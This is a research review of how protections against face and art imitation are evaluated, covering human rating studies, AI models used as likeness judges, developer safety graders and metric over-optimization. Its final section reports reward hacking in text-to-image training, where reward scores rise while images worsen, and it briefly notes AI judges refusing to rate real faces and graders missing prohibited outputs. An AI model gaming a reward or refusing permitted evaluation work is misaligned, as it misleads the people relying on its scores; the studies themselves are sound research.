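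The researchers informed the developers before publication, and the Glaze team responded with version 2.1, which protects against the specific attacks in the study. Those attacks had worked against version 2.0 and an updated version of Mist, another of the three tools. Hönig and colleagues reply that an artist can't upgrade the protection on files others have already downloaded, and that a later attack may defeat the new version too.

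### How the design changes the answer

When raters judge a single imitation, the generator's own failures can be mistaken for the defense's success, as happened with DALL·E-mega. A paired comparison avoids this because the unprotected version has the same weaknesses, but it measures only the effect of protection. If the protected version is always slightly worse but still good enough to sell, the rate is 0% and the defense looks perfect. The defense looks worthless, with a rate of 50%, when both versions are useless, even though nobody has successfully imitated the artist. Collecting both kinds of rating is safer.

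The choice of raters also matters. Hönig and colleagues would have preferred artists, but most of those they approached were reluctant to join a study that might expose the tools' limits. They argue that lay people's opinions still count because lay people buy art. In studies of faces, strangers may judge a defense effective when people who know the victim would not.

An imitator can also try several methods and keep the best picture. When the researchers counted only the best of four methods for each prompt, imitations from protected art matched or beat those from unprotected art. This is a realistic attack, but the same votes both picked the winner and graded it, which inflates the result. Suppose each method has a 30% chance of winning any single vote, regardless of the picture. With five votes per method, the one with the most votes would still win 51% of its votes on average. One group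 of raters should pick the best picture and another should judge it.

Glaze's raters judged protection with a single verdict that combined style and quality. That makes some sense for art, because a client won't pay for an ugly imitation. With faces, raters giving a combined verdict could count a blotchy but recognizable picture of the victim as successful protection.

### People's ratings of protected faces

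Studies of face protection are mostly smaller. The most informative is in *FaceShield* (2024), which proposes a defense against face swapping and related methods. A hundred crowd workers compared photos of 20 people with the deepfakes made from them, and rated from 1 to 7 how much each deepfake differed from the person. The paper reports these ratings alongside ISM for five defenses, four generators and two face datasets.

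*FaceShield* had the lowest ISM and the highest human rating in all eight tests, so the two measures agreed on the clear winner. They did not agree on the other four defenses. Setting ties aside, the defense with the lower ISM had the better human rating in only 18 of 44 pairs, slightly fewer than guessing would give. Most of the ISM differences were tiny, but one larger disagreement is hard to dismiss. These are the results for the generator IP-Adapter on CelebA-HQ:

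| Defense | ISM | Human rating of difference (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | 0.235 | 2.76 |
| Mist | 0.265 | 4.26 |
| PhotoGuard | 0.268 | 4.44 |
| SDST | 0.273 | 4.32 |
| FaceShield | 0.072 | 6.60 |

AdvDM ranks second on ISM, but people rated its faces as by far the most like the real person. The same reversal occurred on the other face collection. All the published averages are multiples of 0.02, which suggests that each comes from about 50 ratings. If individual ratings typically varied by 1.5 points, chance would produce differences of about 0.3 between two averages, far less than the 1.5-point gap between AdvDM and Mist. AdvDM also changed the pixels more than the other three older defenses. Its output may contain texture that interferes with the face recognizer but people ignore, though nobody has tested this.

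Other studies asked people to rank defenses. In *DeContext as Defense* (2025), 20 participants ranked the output of five methods by image quality, fit to the prompt, overall protection and how well it obscured the person's identity. The paper's own method ranked first more often than the other four combined. In *No Way To Steal My Face*, people compared the identity in original and generated images, and 92% of responses favored the paper's method. Like the forced choices between faces, these rankings are relative, so viewers might still recognize the victim in the top-ranked method's output.

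Two papers from 2026 tested defenses against generators that turn a photo into a video. In *I2V-DETACH* (2026), 20 crowd workers rated from 1 to 5 how faithfully each video preserved the source image, and picked the output that protected best. The researchers left protection undefined to avoid favoring their own method. This kept the instructions neutral, but some raters may have judged protection by whether the video showed a different person, and others by whether the video was broken.

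In *Anti-Prompt* (2026), participants saw three videos without knowing which method produced each, and picked the best and worst for consistency and plausibility. They chose the one made with the paper's defense as the worst 79.1% of the time. By this standard, a defense can count as strong protection when a woman's arms melt in the video, even if her face stays intact.

That study also shows how the choice of alternatives affects the result. Participants picked the unprotected video as the best in 59.5% of cases and the one made with a rival defense, I2VGuard, in only 33.5%, so they did see a difference. But they picked I2VGuard's video as the worst hardly more often than the unprotected one (10.9% against 10.0%), because the third video was usually worse than both.

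Some papers draw conclusions about human perception without testing human viewers. *FaceSwapGuard* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) concludes that its defense confuses human viewers, but its evidence is sample images and LPIPS, an automated measure of perceptual difference. With one face swapper, the LPIPS distance between the swapped face and the victim's photo rose only from 0.5426 to 0.5486, about 1%, while match rates on three commercial face-recognition services fell from over 90% to below 4%. These results don't establish how much of a change people would see.

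*How Private is Private?* (2026) came closest to asking a recognition question. It tested de-identification, which alters a face so that the photo no longer shows who the person is. Raters saw the original and altered faces side by side and answered "same person", "different people" or "unsure". The researchers set their quality checks in advance, including one that required raters to recognize identical pictures as the same person. Two of the 24 raters failed the checks, which left 22, short of the target of 30.

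*FLUID* (2025) asked 25 graduate students whether a program had de-identified each face. Many said they relied on small artifacts, sometimes without looking at the face itself. Asking whether an image looks fake may therefore reveal little about whether people recognize the person in it.

Other studies test how people see the protected photo, not what an attacker can make from it. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers tried to pick out the perturbed photo from a pair, and did no better than chance at the smallest perturbation budget. *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* (2025) had 30 people choose which protected photos they would use. Nobody chose the methods that replaced the face with a synthetic one, because the result no longer looked like the right person. In *AuraMask* (2026), 630 participants rated how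 acceptable they found visible filters that hinder face recognition. These results matter because a defense only helps if people are willing to use it, but they don't measure how well it protects them.

A dash in the table means that no figure turned up.

| Study | Raters | Question | Agreement between raters | Recognition or harm rated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *FaceShield* | 100 | How far does the deepfake depart from the person? | – | Likeness only |
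| *DeContext as Defense* | 20 | Which output best obscures identity, looks best and protects best? | – | Likeness only |
| *No Way To Steal My Face* | – | How similar is the identity in the two images? | – | Likeness only |
| *I2V-DETACH* | 20 | How much of the source image remains? Which output protects best? | – | Neither |
| *Anti-Prompt* | – | Which video is the best, and which the worst? | – | Neither |
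| *How Private is Private?* | 22 | Same person, different people or unsure? | – | Identity match, side by side |
| *FLUID* | 25 | Has a program de-identified this face? | – | Neither |
| *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* | 26 | Which photo is perturbed? | Standard deviation of 0.29 at one budget | Neither |
| *Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* | 30 | Which protected photo would you use? | – | Neither |
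| *AuraMask* | 630 | How acceptable is this filter? | – | Neither |

The missing figures on rater agreement matter because an average rating, like an average ISM, hides variation. An average rating of 4 can mean that every rater saw a moderate likeness, or that half saw the victim and half saw a stranger.

### A study closer to harm

A more direct study would start with volunteers who let researchers misuse their photos. *Imago Obscura* (2025), which tested a privacy tool, shows that people will bring personal photos to a study. Its 15 participants each brought two photos they had shared online and two they had held back over privacy concerns.

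The researchers would fine-tune one generator on clean copies of each volunteer's photos and another on protected copies, then place the volunteer in harmless scenes that never took place, such as an office party. To simulate a determined attacker, someone who takes no part in the rating would pick the best likeness from perhaps 100 images per generator. Acquaintances would see the chosen images mixed with pictures of strangers and answer these questions in order:

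1. Do you know anyone in this picture? If so, who?
2. Which of these four people does it show?
3. Did this scene really happen?

The open question has to come first because the second question reveals the candidates. The second question is useful because its answers are right or wrong. A guess is right 25% of the time, so if 40% of acquaintances choose correctly, about (0.40 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 20% recognized the volunteer. *SketchXplain* (2026) used a similar task to test whether sketches of faces conceal identity, with 37 participants who had passed a screening test.

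No rater should see both the clean and the protected version of the same volunteer, since the clean one would give away the answer, so the study would need many raters. It could follow *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025), which showed each of its 1,135 adult raters only 12 images from a single experiment and barred them from later ones. Thirty volunteers with ten acquaintances each would provide 300 raters, 150 for each version. If recognition fell from 80% to 40%, the margin of error on the difference would be about ten percentage points, or somewhat more because answers about the same volunteer tend to be alike.

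The volunteers would also rate the images and how upset they would be if one reached their family or employer. They should see every image before any acquaintance does and be able to veto it. The researchers would have to tell the acquaintances afterward that the scenes were invented. They would also have to delete the fine-tuned models, because anyone who obtained them could use them for abuse.

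Even with these precautions, the study could not test the worst images. Researchers should not make sexual pictures of volunteers, because a leak would do lasting damage even if they had consented. With harmless scenes, researchers can measure how often people recognize a likeness and believe the image is real, but not how much a degrading image hurts. Children could not take part, although classmates make sexual images of them.

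Volunteers' ratings of distress would probably understate the injury, because volunteers have consented and lack of consent is a large part of what people object to. Researchers could interview victims of deepfakes, but should not show them new fake images of themselves.

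## Using AI models as judges of likeness and harm

Human studies are slow, and most of those on protected faces had few raters. Some researchers therefore ask similar questions of a vision-language model, an AI system that takes images and text and answers in text. A tester can ask it about likeness, visible damage and nudity separately, which no face recognizer allows. Like any other score, its answers are a proxy and need to be checked against people's answers.

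### From a rubric to a score

The tester gives the model a photo of the real person, the generated image and a written rubric that describes the scale and what to compare. The model returns a number and usually a short reason. A script then extracts and averages the numbers.

*Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (2026) prompts vision language models to rate the similarity of two faces from 0 to 1 and justify the score in writing. In one example, Google's open model Gemma gave two faces 0.55 and mentioned their similar oval shape and high cheekbones. A reader can check whether the faces have those features, but many unrelated people share them, so an accurate justification doesn't show that the score is right.

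The wording of the rubric also affects the score. If it counts skin texture as part of identity, a blotchy picture of the victim may get a low likeness score even though people can still recognize her.

### The GPT-4V test in *SimAC*

In the 2024 supplement to *SimAC*, Wang and colleagues used GPT-4V, an early OpenAI model that could read images, to judge likeness. Each of the 50 test images was a grid of four faces, with the person's clean portrait at the top left and the output of three defenses in the other positions. GPT-4V scored each output's similarity to the portrait from 0 to 10, using a rubric that included skin texture and facial expression. Only 35 of the 50 responses were valid.

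| Defense | Position in the grid | Total score | Average over 35 grids |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdvDM | Top right | 86 | 2.5 |
| *Anti-DreamBooth* | Bottom left | 74 | 2.1 |
| *Anti-DreamBooth* with SimAC | Bottom right | 61 | 1.7 |

A lower score counts as better protection, so SimAC came out ahead. But the researchers had first removed every image in which a detector found no face. For the three prompts they name, the detector rejected 87% to 97% of the images made under *Anti-DreamBooth* with SimAC, and 35% to 70% of those made under AdvDM. GPT-4V therefore scored only a small, unusual part of SimAC's output. These may be the images an attacker would keep, but their average score does not measure how well the defense works overall.

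Another weakness of the grid is that each defense always had the same position. GPT-4V was also not supposed to give ties, because the prompt required the scores to have "a certain degree of difference". The total scores decrease in the order the prompt lists the positions. A model that tended to give later images lower scores would produce this ranking even if the defenses were equally good. The prompt included an instruction to ignore the order, but shuffling the positions would have been a better precaution.

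The ranking may still be correct, since ISM averaged over the same three prompts gives the same order (0.29, 0.23 and 0.18). But Wang and colleagues wanted GPT-4V to simulate human judgment more accurately than a face recognizer does, and they collected no human ratings to check whether it did.

The 15 missing responses are also unexplained. GPT-4V may have refused to compare photos of real people. Refusals could bias a test, because a model may refuse more often when a picture looks like an ordinary photo of a real person. The best likenesses would then drop out of the average, and weak defenses would benefit most. Published refusal rates for current models on this task are hard to find. Testers should report refusal rates separately for each defense.

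### How often GPT-4o agrees with people

Peng, Cui and colleagues (2025) compared an AI judge with human raters in *DreamBench++*. They ran seven personalization methods on 150 subjects, with nine prompts for each subject. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated how well each image preserved its subject, from 0 (no resemblance) to 4 (nearly identical). Seven trained annotators used the same scale, and at least two rated each image.

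The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement) / (disagreement expected by chance)

Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Averaged over the seven methods, alpha was 0.65 between human raters and 0.52 between GPT-4o and people. Peng and colleagues describe this as 79.64% agreement, but that figure compares the two alphas and does not mean that GPT-4o gave 80% of the images the same score as people did.

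GPT-4o agreed with people much less on some methods than on others. Both rated IP-Adapter-Plus best at preserving its subjects, but on its images alpha between GPT-4o and people was only 0.37, compared with 0.60 between people. GPT-4o also gave all seven methods a higher average score than people did, and it ranked two of them in the opposite order. The results provide little evidence about human faces, because only 20 of the 150 subjects were people.

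Asking GPT-4o to explain its reasoning before scoring did not improve its agreement with human raters on likeness. In one example, a helmet hid the subject's face. Human raters gave a 1, as did GPT-4o when it scored without an explanation. With an explanation, GPT-4o gave a 3. Its explanation described the facial resemblance as hard to judge but discounted this because other elements matched.

The choice of model also made a large difference. A newer version of GPT-4o raised the ratio of the two alphas from 79% to 84%, while Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro reached only 63% with the same procedure. A score from "GPT" is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers name the version.

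A much simpler metric comes close to GPT-4o on the same ratings. *MaSC* (Bartkowiak, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) separates the subject of the reference photo from its background and divides the subject into small patches. It matches each patch to the most similar patch anywhere in the generated image, then averages the similarities. Agreement with human ratings, measured by alpha, was 0.47 for this metric, 0.50 for GPT-4o and 0.43 for GPT-4V. CLIP-I, which compares whole pictures, reached 0.14. Part of a judge's advantage over older scores may therefore come from ignoring the background, which doesn't require a language model.

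Bartkowiak and colleagues left out images in which the subject filled less than 5% of the picture, partly because the generator had often failed to draw the subject. That is sensible when comparing metrics of likeness, but in a test of a defense, those images may be cases where the defense worked.

### The missing spot on the beagle

*Finer-Personalization Rank* (Kilrain, Carlyn and colleagues, 2025) argues that these judges miss the details that distinguish one individual from another. Its example is a beagle with a distinctive spot on its head. CLIP and the GPT-based score from *DreamBench++* both give high likeness ratings to two generated images of a beagle without the right markings.

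They propose a retrieval test instead, in which a network ranks real photos of similar animals by their similarity to the generated image. The generator has preserved the dog's identity if photos of that dog rank above those of other beagles. With real photos as the queries, a network trained to identify individual animals scored 0.80, where 1 means that every photo of the right animal ranked above all the others. CLIP scored 0.49.

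Kilrain and colleagues used images of birds, cars and wild animals, not human faces. If the same problem occurs with faces, a judge might give a high score to any young woman with the victim's hair color and build. It would then underrate a defense that had replaced the victim's face with a similar stranger's. Ranking a gallery of the victim, her sister and several women who look like them by likeness to the generated image would expose the error. The ranking would still depend on the network that produced it, so people would have to check the ranking too.

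### Eighteen questions about one picture

Another way to bring a judge closer to human opinion is to divide its task into smaller questions. In *Human Preference-Aligned Concept Customization Benchmark via Decomposed Evaluation*, Ishikawa, Fujii and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate each image from 1 to 5 on 18 aspects, such as the number of people, their clothing, their actions and facial similarity. They then averaged the ratings and rescaled the result to give a final score from 1 to 10.

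Twelve members of the researchers' laboratory rated 720 images from six generators. The average of GPT-4o's separate scores had a correlation of 0.78 with these ratings, compared with 0.67 when GPT-4o gave a single overall score and 0.23 for the face-recognition score. Weighting the separate scores to fit the human ratings gave a slightly lower correlation, about 0.75, probably because weights learned from some generators did not suit others.

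This result does not show that GPT-4o measures likeness better than a face recognizer, because the raters scored their overall preference, including whether the picture followed the prompt. A face recognizer was bound to do badly by that standard, since it cannot tell, for example, whether two people are shaking hands. The images also depicted only two people, both AI-generated, so the test covered very little variation between faces.

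The final score is especially unsuitable for testing defenses because it gives facial similarity so little weight. Lowering that rating from 5 to 1 while leaving the other 17 unchanged reduces the average by 4/18, or 0.22, and the final score by only half a point out of ten, so an image of a complete stranger could still get 9.5.

A tester could use the facial-similarity rating alone, but its rubric, which Ishikawa and colleagues print in their supplement, also has problems. It counts expression as part of likeness, so a picture of the victim crying could lose points when compared with a smiling reference photo. It also sets GPT-4o's deduction at only three points if the face differs but features such as the hairstyle remain. The correlation of 0.78 does not apply to this rating, because the raters never scored likeness separately.

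### Newer models and faces

In 2026, *Demographic Fairness in Multimodal LLMs* tested how well nine fairly small open models could judge whether two sets of photos show the same person. It reports the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where a model is as likely to accept different people as a match as it is to reject the same person. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, one of the better general-purpose models, had an equal error rate of 10% on one collection and 35% on another, compared with 50% for guessing.

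The first collection has more photos of each person, so the researchers could average many comparisons. Someone judging a single deepfake can't do this. Some models also gave very coarse scores, and one used only two values, which is too few to show a small loss of likeness.

*What If This Source Had Never Been Used?* (2026) used two newer open models, Qwen3-VL and Gemma 3, to check whether generated images showed the right character. Both were almost perfect on clear cases. Neither accepted any of the 528 images that should have shown the wrong character, and between them they rejected only one of the 216 pictures used to train the generator. But Qwen3-VL had helped select those pictures, so its near-perfect result on them is partly circular.

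One of the researchers then labeled 200 generated images. Qwen3-VL agreed with these labels on 80% of the images and Gemma 3 on 66%. The researchers deliberately included cases on which the models disagreed, so the sample was harder to judge than the full set. But those cases affected the conclusions, because the apparent gain from one generation method depended on which model was the judge. The images showed characters instead of real people, and labels from one person can't be used to measure how much people disagree.

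*No Way To Steal My Face* tested its defense by asking both people and a GPT model to pick the generated image that differed most from the original face. The model favored the paper's defense in 94% of comparisons, close to the 92% of human responses. But these totals don't show that the model adds information as a judge, because a program that always chose the paper's defense without looking at any image would have matched 92% of the human responses. Showing that would require comparing the model's answers with people's case by case, especially where people preferred a rival defense.

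In *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash agreed well with people on a different task, judging mainly whether images followed their prompts. Its scores had a rank correlation of 0.87 with human labels on 500 pairs of prompts and images, and agreement was highest for prompts about ordinary objects. Checking whether a picture contains an object is very different from deciding whether a distorted face belongs to a particular person. No published study appears to have compared the strongest current models with people, image by image, on faces generated from protected photos.

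### How developers grade their own systems

Companies that run generators also use automated graders, but usually to measure how often their systems produce something their rules prohibit, whereas tests of protective perturbations measure how much likeness remains.

OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) is the developer's report on the risks and safeguards of Sora 2, a model that generates video and sound. OpenAI lists the misuse of likeness and deceptive content among the risks, and Sora 2's filters scan video frames, scene descriptions and audio transcripts. At launch, OpenAI also restricted uploads of images of photorealistic people. This restriction prevents some misuse without any judgment about harm, but it also blocks people who want to animate a photo of themselves.

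The 2026 cards for OpenAI's image generators describe tests of the whole system. For *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, released in April, OpenAI wrote difficult prompts meant to produce prohibited images and used an automated evaluation to measure how well the combined safeguards worked. The September card for *ChatGPT Images 2.5* says that evaluation had moved away from matching images to a list of categories and toward measuring the real risk of harmful output, based on how harm occurs in the product.

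The usual summary of such a test is a pass rate, the share of attempts that produce no prohibited output. Its accuracy depends on the grader. Suppose 1,000 attempts yield 40 prohibited images and the grader recognizes only 20 of them. The reported pass rate is 98% but the true rate is 96%, so the system produces twice as many prohibited images as reported.

Human reviewers can find such errors only if they also look at images the grader passed. In this example, 20 of those 980 images are prohibited, so a random sample of 100 would contain about two, too few to estimate the error rate for likeness misuse. Reviewers would need a larger sample or one with extra pictures of real people. The problem is worse if the filter and the grader rely on similar models, because the grader is then most likely to miss the images that got past the filter.

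Even a perfectly measured pass rate doesn't account for an attacker's persistence, though someone who keeps trying needs only one success. It also doesn't measure how severe the failures are, since a mildly suggestive picture and a realistic sexual video of a named woman each count as one failure. A system could also pass every attempt by refusing to depict anyone.

### Judging harm from the picture alone

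A good judge needs only the two images to assess resemblance. Some parts of harm are also visible in the images, so a vision-language model could assess what ISM misses in tests of nudification. A tester could ask the model whether the edit exposed the body and whether the result looks realistic, then check both answers against human ratings.

An AI judge cannot tell from a video alone whether the person shown consented to it. OpenAI's *Creating with Sora safely* describes settings for people who let others use their likeness as a "character" in Sora. They can see and delete any video that includes their character, including other users' drafts. They can also turn on stricter limits on embarrassing situations and major changes to their appearance. The same clip of a man slipping on a banana peel may therefore be acceptable under one person's settings but not another's.

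Those stricter settings also keep the person's identity broadly consistent. A close likeness counts as protection here because the person agreed to appear and does not want the software to distort her, whereas it would count as a failure in a test of a perturbation.

Believability raises a different problem, because a model can be better at spotting fakes than the viewers it is supposed to represent. *Frontier vision-language models have overtaken young adults at detecting AI-generated portraits* (2026) compared 19 models with people on real and generated faces. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 did better than the average young adult. If such a model recognizes a defended image as fake, the victim's classmates may still think it is real. A tester who wants to predict their reaction needs a model that makes the same mistakes they do.

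Developers can give a grader more context, such as the caption, the conversation that produced the image and a record of consent. This would help the grader recognize the harm when a student posts a poor likeness under a classmate's name, since the name is in the caption. But the grader would then rely on the consent record being true. A man who uploads photos of his former girlfriend can falsely tick a box saying she agreed, and the grader can't tell from the photos that she didn't.

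## What happens when defenses are optimized against a metric

An attacker can mislead an automated grader by giving it false information. Developers can also unintentionally mislead themselves if they use the same score to build a safeguard and to judge it. This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, which holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it a target.

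### Picking the best score

Suppose a team has many versions of a defense, and the score of each version is its true protection plus an error. The two parts are independent, follow bell curves and vary equally from version to version. A version that scores 3 above average may owe this to good protection or to a lucky error. Because both vary equally, each accounts for half of the lead on average:

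expected true advantage = 3 × (variance of protection) / (variance of protection + variance of error) = 3 × 1/2 = 1.5

The team is still right to choose this version, but its score overstates the improvement by a factor of two. If the score's error had nine times the variance of the true protection, the expected advantage would be only 0.3.

Testing more versions of a defense raises the highest score, but also the amount by which that score overstates the defense's protection. If each score is the sum of true protection and measurement error, and the two are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the best of ten versions will score about 2.2 above average and the best of 100 about 3.5. On average, half of each lead will come from measurement error.

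This happens even with defenses like the one in *Anti-DreamBooth*, whose algorithm never uses a face recognizer. Its developers may look at the scores when they choose the number of training steps or decide which variant to publish. This overstatement is easy to detect, because the winner's expected lead drops to 1.5 when the team grades it again with a second metric whose errors are unrelated to those of the first.

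### Optimizing the score directly

Some defenses optimize the recognizer's score directly. The score's error as a measure of protection is then no longer random, because the algorithm changes it. If adding a faint texture to the cheeks lowers the similarity faster than changing the shape of the nose, projected gradient descent will add the texture. The defense's score can improve by 3 with no gain in protection. Dividing the improvement by two won't correct for this, since the size of the error depends on how many such shortcuts the recognizer has and how long the algorithm searches for them.

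In *Edit Away and My Face Will not Stay*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) present FaceLock, a defense against photo editing. While developing it, they found that a perturbation optimized only against a face recognizer barely survived the editing. In their example, an attacker edits a portrait to put the person in a police suit. The similarity between the edited face and the original was 0.901 with this perturbation, compared with 0.972 without protection.

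The researchers then included the editor's encoder and decoder in the optimization. The similarity score fell sharply, but the edited picture still resembled the person. A penalty meant to force larger pixel changes mostly shifted the colors. The final version of FaceLock also pushes apart the features that a general image network extracts from the two pictures. This brought the similarity down to 0.093, and the face visibly changed. The evidence is a single portrait that they judged by eye, and the scores come from the recognizer they had optimized against.

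### A swapped face that outscored a real photo

The clearest measurements of a gap between an identity score and human judgment come from research for film production. *MYSTIQUE* (Cheng, Hyde and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that can put an actor's face on a stunt double while keeping the double's expression, pose and lighting. The paper compares it with other programs, including InSwapper, a face swapper from 2022. InSwapper receives the actor's identity as an ArcFace embedding, so it has no information about the actor's face beyond what ArcFace records.

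The comparison used photos of 240 people. InSwapper and MYSTIQUE each received 24 photos of the target, the person whose face they had to reproduce. The researchers set aside another 24 photos of the target and scored each result by its average similarity to them. They calculated the score with three recognizers.

| Image | ArcFace | AdaFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real photo of the target | 0.677 | 0.656 | 0.736 |
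| InSwapper | 0.715 | 0.690 | 0.706 |
| MYSTIQUE | 0.601 | 0.573 | 0.647 |
| GPT-Image | 0.414 | 0.369 | 0.567 |
| Photo of another person | 0.011 | 0.012 | 0.012 |

ArcFace scored InSwapper's faces as more similar to the target than a real photo of the target. Averaging probably explains this. InSwapper received the average of 24 embeddings, which lies closer to the center of the person's photos than a typical photo does. If two photos of the same person usually have a similarity of 0.677, each has a similarity of about √0.677 = 0.82 to that center. A generated face whose embedding lies exactly at the center could therefore score around 0.8 without looking any more like the person than a photo does. Given only one photo, InSwapper scored 0.606, below the score of a real photo.

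The researchers also asked 42 professional data labelers to compare the results. In each trial, a rater saw three photos of the target, the picture that supplied the pose, and two unlabeled results, one from MYSTIQUE and one from a rival program. The rater picked the result that looked more like the target and, separately, the one that looked more realistic, with no option to call a tie. In the 1,726 likeness trials against eight rivals, including InSwapper, raters chose MYSTIQUE 90% of the time. In the 210 trials against InSwapper, they chose it 98% of the time.

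Face shape may be part of the reason. Cheng and colleagues point out that face recognizers respond little to it. In a separate test on computer-rendered characters, InSwapper's results largely kept the jawline of the person being replaced, scoring 0.81 on a scale from 0 (no trace of that jawline) to 1 (a copy). MYSTIQUE's results scored 0.34.

Agreement between raters looks low at first. Two raters who judged the same pair of results chose the same one 82.0% of the time. Because most answers favored MYSTIQUE, they would have agreed 72.6% of the time by chance, so:

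κ = (0.820 − 0.726) / (1 − 0.726) = 0.34

This value partly reflects how one-sided the answers were, and it does not cast much doubt on a 98% majority.

The overlap between the two questions is a bigger concern, since raters gave the same answer for likeness and realism in 87% of all trials. InSwapper draws faces at only 128 by 128 pixels, half MYSTIQUE's resolution in each direction. Raters also found MYSTIQUE's result more realistic in 98% of the trials against InSwapper, and some may have picked the sharper face when asked about likeness. But when raters found the rival's result more realistic, they still chose MYSTIQUE's as the better likeness 43% of the time. The 98% figure probably overstates the difference in likeness, but it is hard to reconcile with a score above that of a real photo.

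In 63% of trials, raters judged that faces from GPT-Image, a commercial image model, looked more like the target than those from MYSTIQUE, the researchers' own program, although GPT-Image scored only 0.414 on ArcFace. InSwapper scored highest on ArcFace, followed by MYSTIQUE and then GPT-Image, but the raters' choices suggest the reverse order. Realism may have influenced those choices, since raters found GPT-Image's faces more realistic in 85% of the trials.

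This study shows that when a system is built around a recognizer, that recognizer's score can be far from what people see. It does not show how often defenses get undeserved low scores, because a generator's developers want a high identity score, while a defender wants a low one. The mismatch may occur even more easily with low scores, because a face's embedding must point toward one particular person to score 0.715 but can point almost anywhere else to score near zero.

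A low recognizer score on a generated face is somewhat better evidence than an equally low score on the perturbed photo itself. Defenders can change only the photo, and the generator then draws a new picture, which may remove patterns that fool the recognizer but not people. This happened to FaceLock's first version.

### Unreadable to software but familiar to friends

*Make Identity Unextractable yet Perceptible* presents PerceptFace, a method designed to produce recognizable faces with low identity scores. It is meant for people who want their friends, but not software, to recognize them in shared photos. PerceptFace separates a face into its ArcFace embedding and everything else, such as hair and lighting. It changes the embedding, generates a new face from the two parts and pastes it into the photo. During training, a penalty discourages visible changes, especially to the mouth and eyes,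 where people notice them most.

Four openly available recognizers failed to match between 91% and 99% of the altered faces to the originals, and two commercial services, Amazon's and Face++, failed on at least 99%. With IR152, one of the open recognizers, the average similarity between the altered face and the original was 0.03 or less, about the same as between two strangers' faces. With FaceNet, it was between 0.31 and 0.37.

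To test whether people could still recognize the faces, the researchers showed 30 participants sets of nine photos. Three photos in each set showed a celebrity, and PerceptFace had altered one of the three. Participants had to find all the photos of the celebrity. Of the 564 answers from people who knew the celebrity, 513 (91%) included the altered photo. Someone who picked three photos at random would include it a third of the time.

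Participants saw whole photos, most of which included the upper body, so they could use hair, clothes and setting as well as the face. The recognition software used different photos, cropped to the face. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the participants' recognition came from the face, though the source of recognition may hardly matter to a victim. If a defended photo editor produced pictures like these, ISM could indicate nearly perfect protection even though most people who knew her would recognize her at once.

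### When a different recognizer does the grading

Like NullSwap, the defense in *FaceSwapGuard* makes a face recognizer extract the wrong identity from a photo. Wang and colleagues optimized the perturbation against either FaceNet or ArcFace, ran the protected photos through two face swappers, and graded the output with three recognizers. The table shows how often each recognizer matched the swapped face to the victim.

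| Face swapper | Optimized against | Matched by FaceNet | Matched by ArcFace | Matched by CosFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaceShifter | No defense | 99.7% | 96.2% | 87.2% |
| FaceShifter | FaceNet | 0.1% | 10.6% | 8.1% |
| FaceShifter | ArcFace | 3.6% | 1.9% | 4.1% |
| SimSwap | No defense | 99.2% | 93.9% | 81.3% |
| SimSwap | FaceNet | 2.3% | 23.8% | 15.5% |
| SimSwap | ArcFace | 6.5% | 4.3% | 8.0% |

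In every test, the recognizer the defense was optimized against found the fewest matches. With SimSwap and a perturbation optimized against FaceNet, ArcFace found ten times as many matches as FaceNet. The defense still removed most matches, whichever recognizer was used to count them.

The researchers tried to reduce overfitting to one recognizer, for example by randomly blurring, resizing and cropping the photo during optimization. Without these changes, ArcFace's match rate on SimSwap would have been 49% instead of 23.8%.

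Perturbations optimized against ArcFace worked better overall. The researchers suggest that this is because ArcFace has the same underlying architecture as the networks the swappers use to extract identity. If so, the optimization changed the faces the swappers produced as well as improving the score. A low score can therefore still be informative when a defense was designed to achieve it.

*AuraMask* reports a much larger gap for its filters, which imitate those on Instagram. The developers trained one set of filters against ArcFace alone and another against both ArcFace and VGGFace. They then tested how often a recognizer matched a filtered photo to its own original. Without a filter, the rate is 100%. These are the ranges for four filters:

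| Trained against | Matched by ArcFace | Matched by VGGFace | Matched by FaceNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 0.6–1.5% | 99.6–100% | 87.4–96.9% |
| ArcFace and VGGFace | 1.1–8.7% | 7.7–20.0% | 9.6–33.9% |

Anyone who tested the first set with ArcFace alone would think the filters were nearly perfect, even though VGGFace matched almost every photo. Training against two recognizers also gave much better protection against the third, FaceNet, but it made the visible damage worse, altering noses and adding ghostly shapes around the person. The better results with FaceNet may therefore come partly from changes that people would also see.

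Protection can also fade when a recognition service updates its software. PerceptFace reports a test of examples from four older methods on Face++, which matched all of them to the right person. The paper attributes this to updates, but the examples were cropped out of other images, which may have weakened the perturbations.

### Optimizing images for quality scores

Developers also optimize image generators against metrics, often by training them to earn high scores from reward models, programs that predict how much people will like an image. *Pareto-Guided Optimal Transport for Multi-Reward Alignment* (2026) describes a common result, called reward hacking, in which the scores rise while people find the images worse.

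Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same generator separately on several scores. Training usually improved the targeted score and closely related ones but worsened other kinds. A score based on human preference led to garish colors, while one based on object detection led to simple scenes with the object in the middle. Extra limbs and warped objects appeared with every score, and also when the researchers combined two. None of the scores reliably penalized these flaws.

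The researchers then collected 202 pairs of images in which people had found visible artifacts in one image but not the other. MANIQA, a no-reference quality score, rated the image without visible artifacts higher in only 80 pairs, which is worse than chance.

Other studies report similar results. In *Moment- and Power-Spectrum-Based Gaussianity Regularization for Text-to-Image Models* (2025), an aesthetic score rose during optimization while two scores left out of the optimization steadily fell. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (2025) found that optimizing a score for human preference tended to reduce image quality. *Guardians of Image Quality* (2024) notes that optimizing an image for a quality score can make the image worse. In *Stochastic BIQA* (2024), Shumitskaya, Pautov and colleagues warn that developers could exploit this in public benchmarks.

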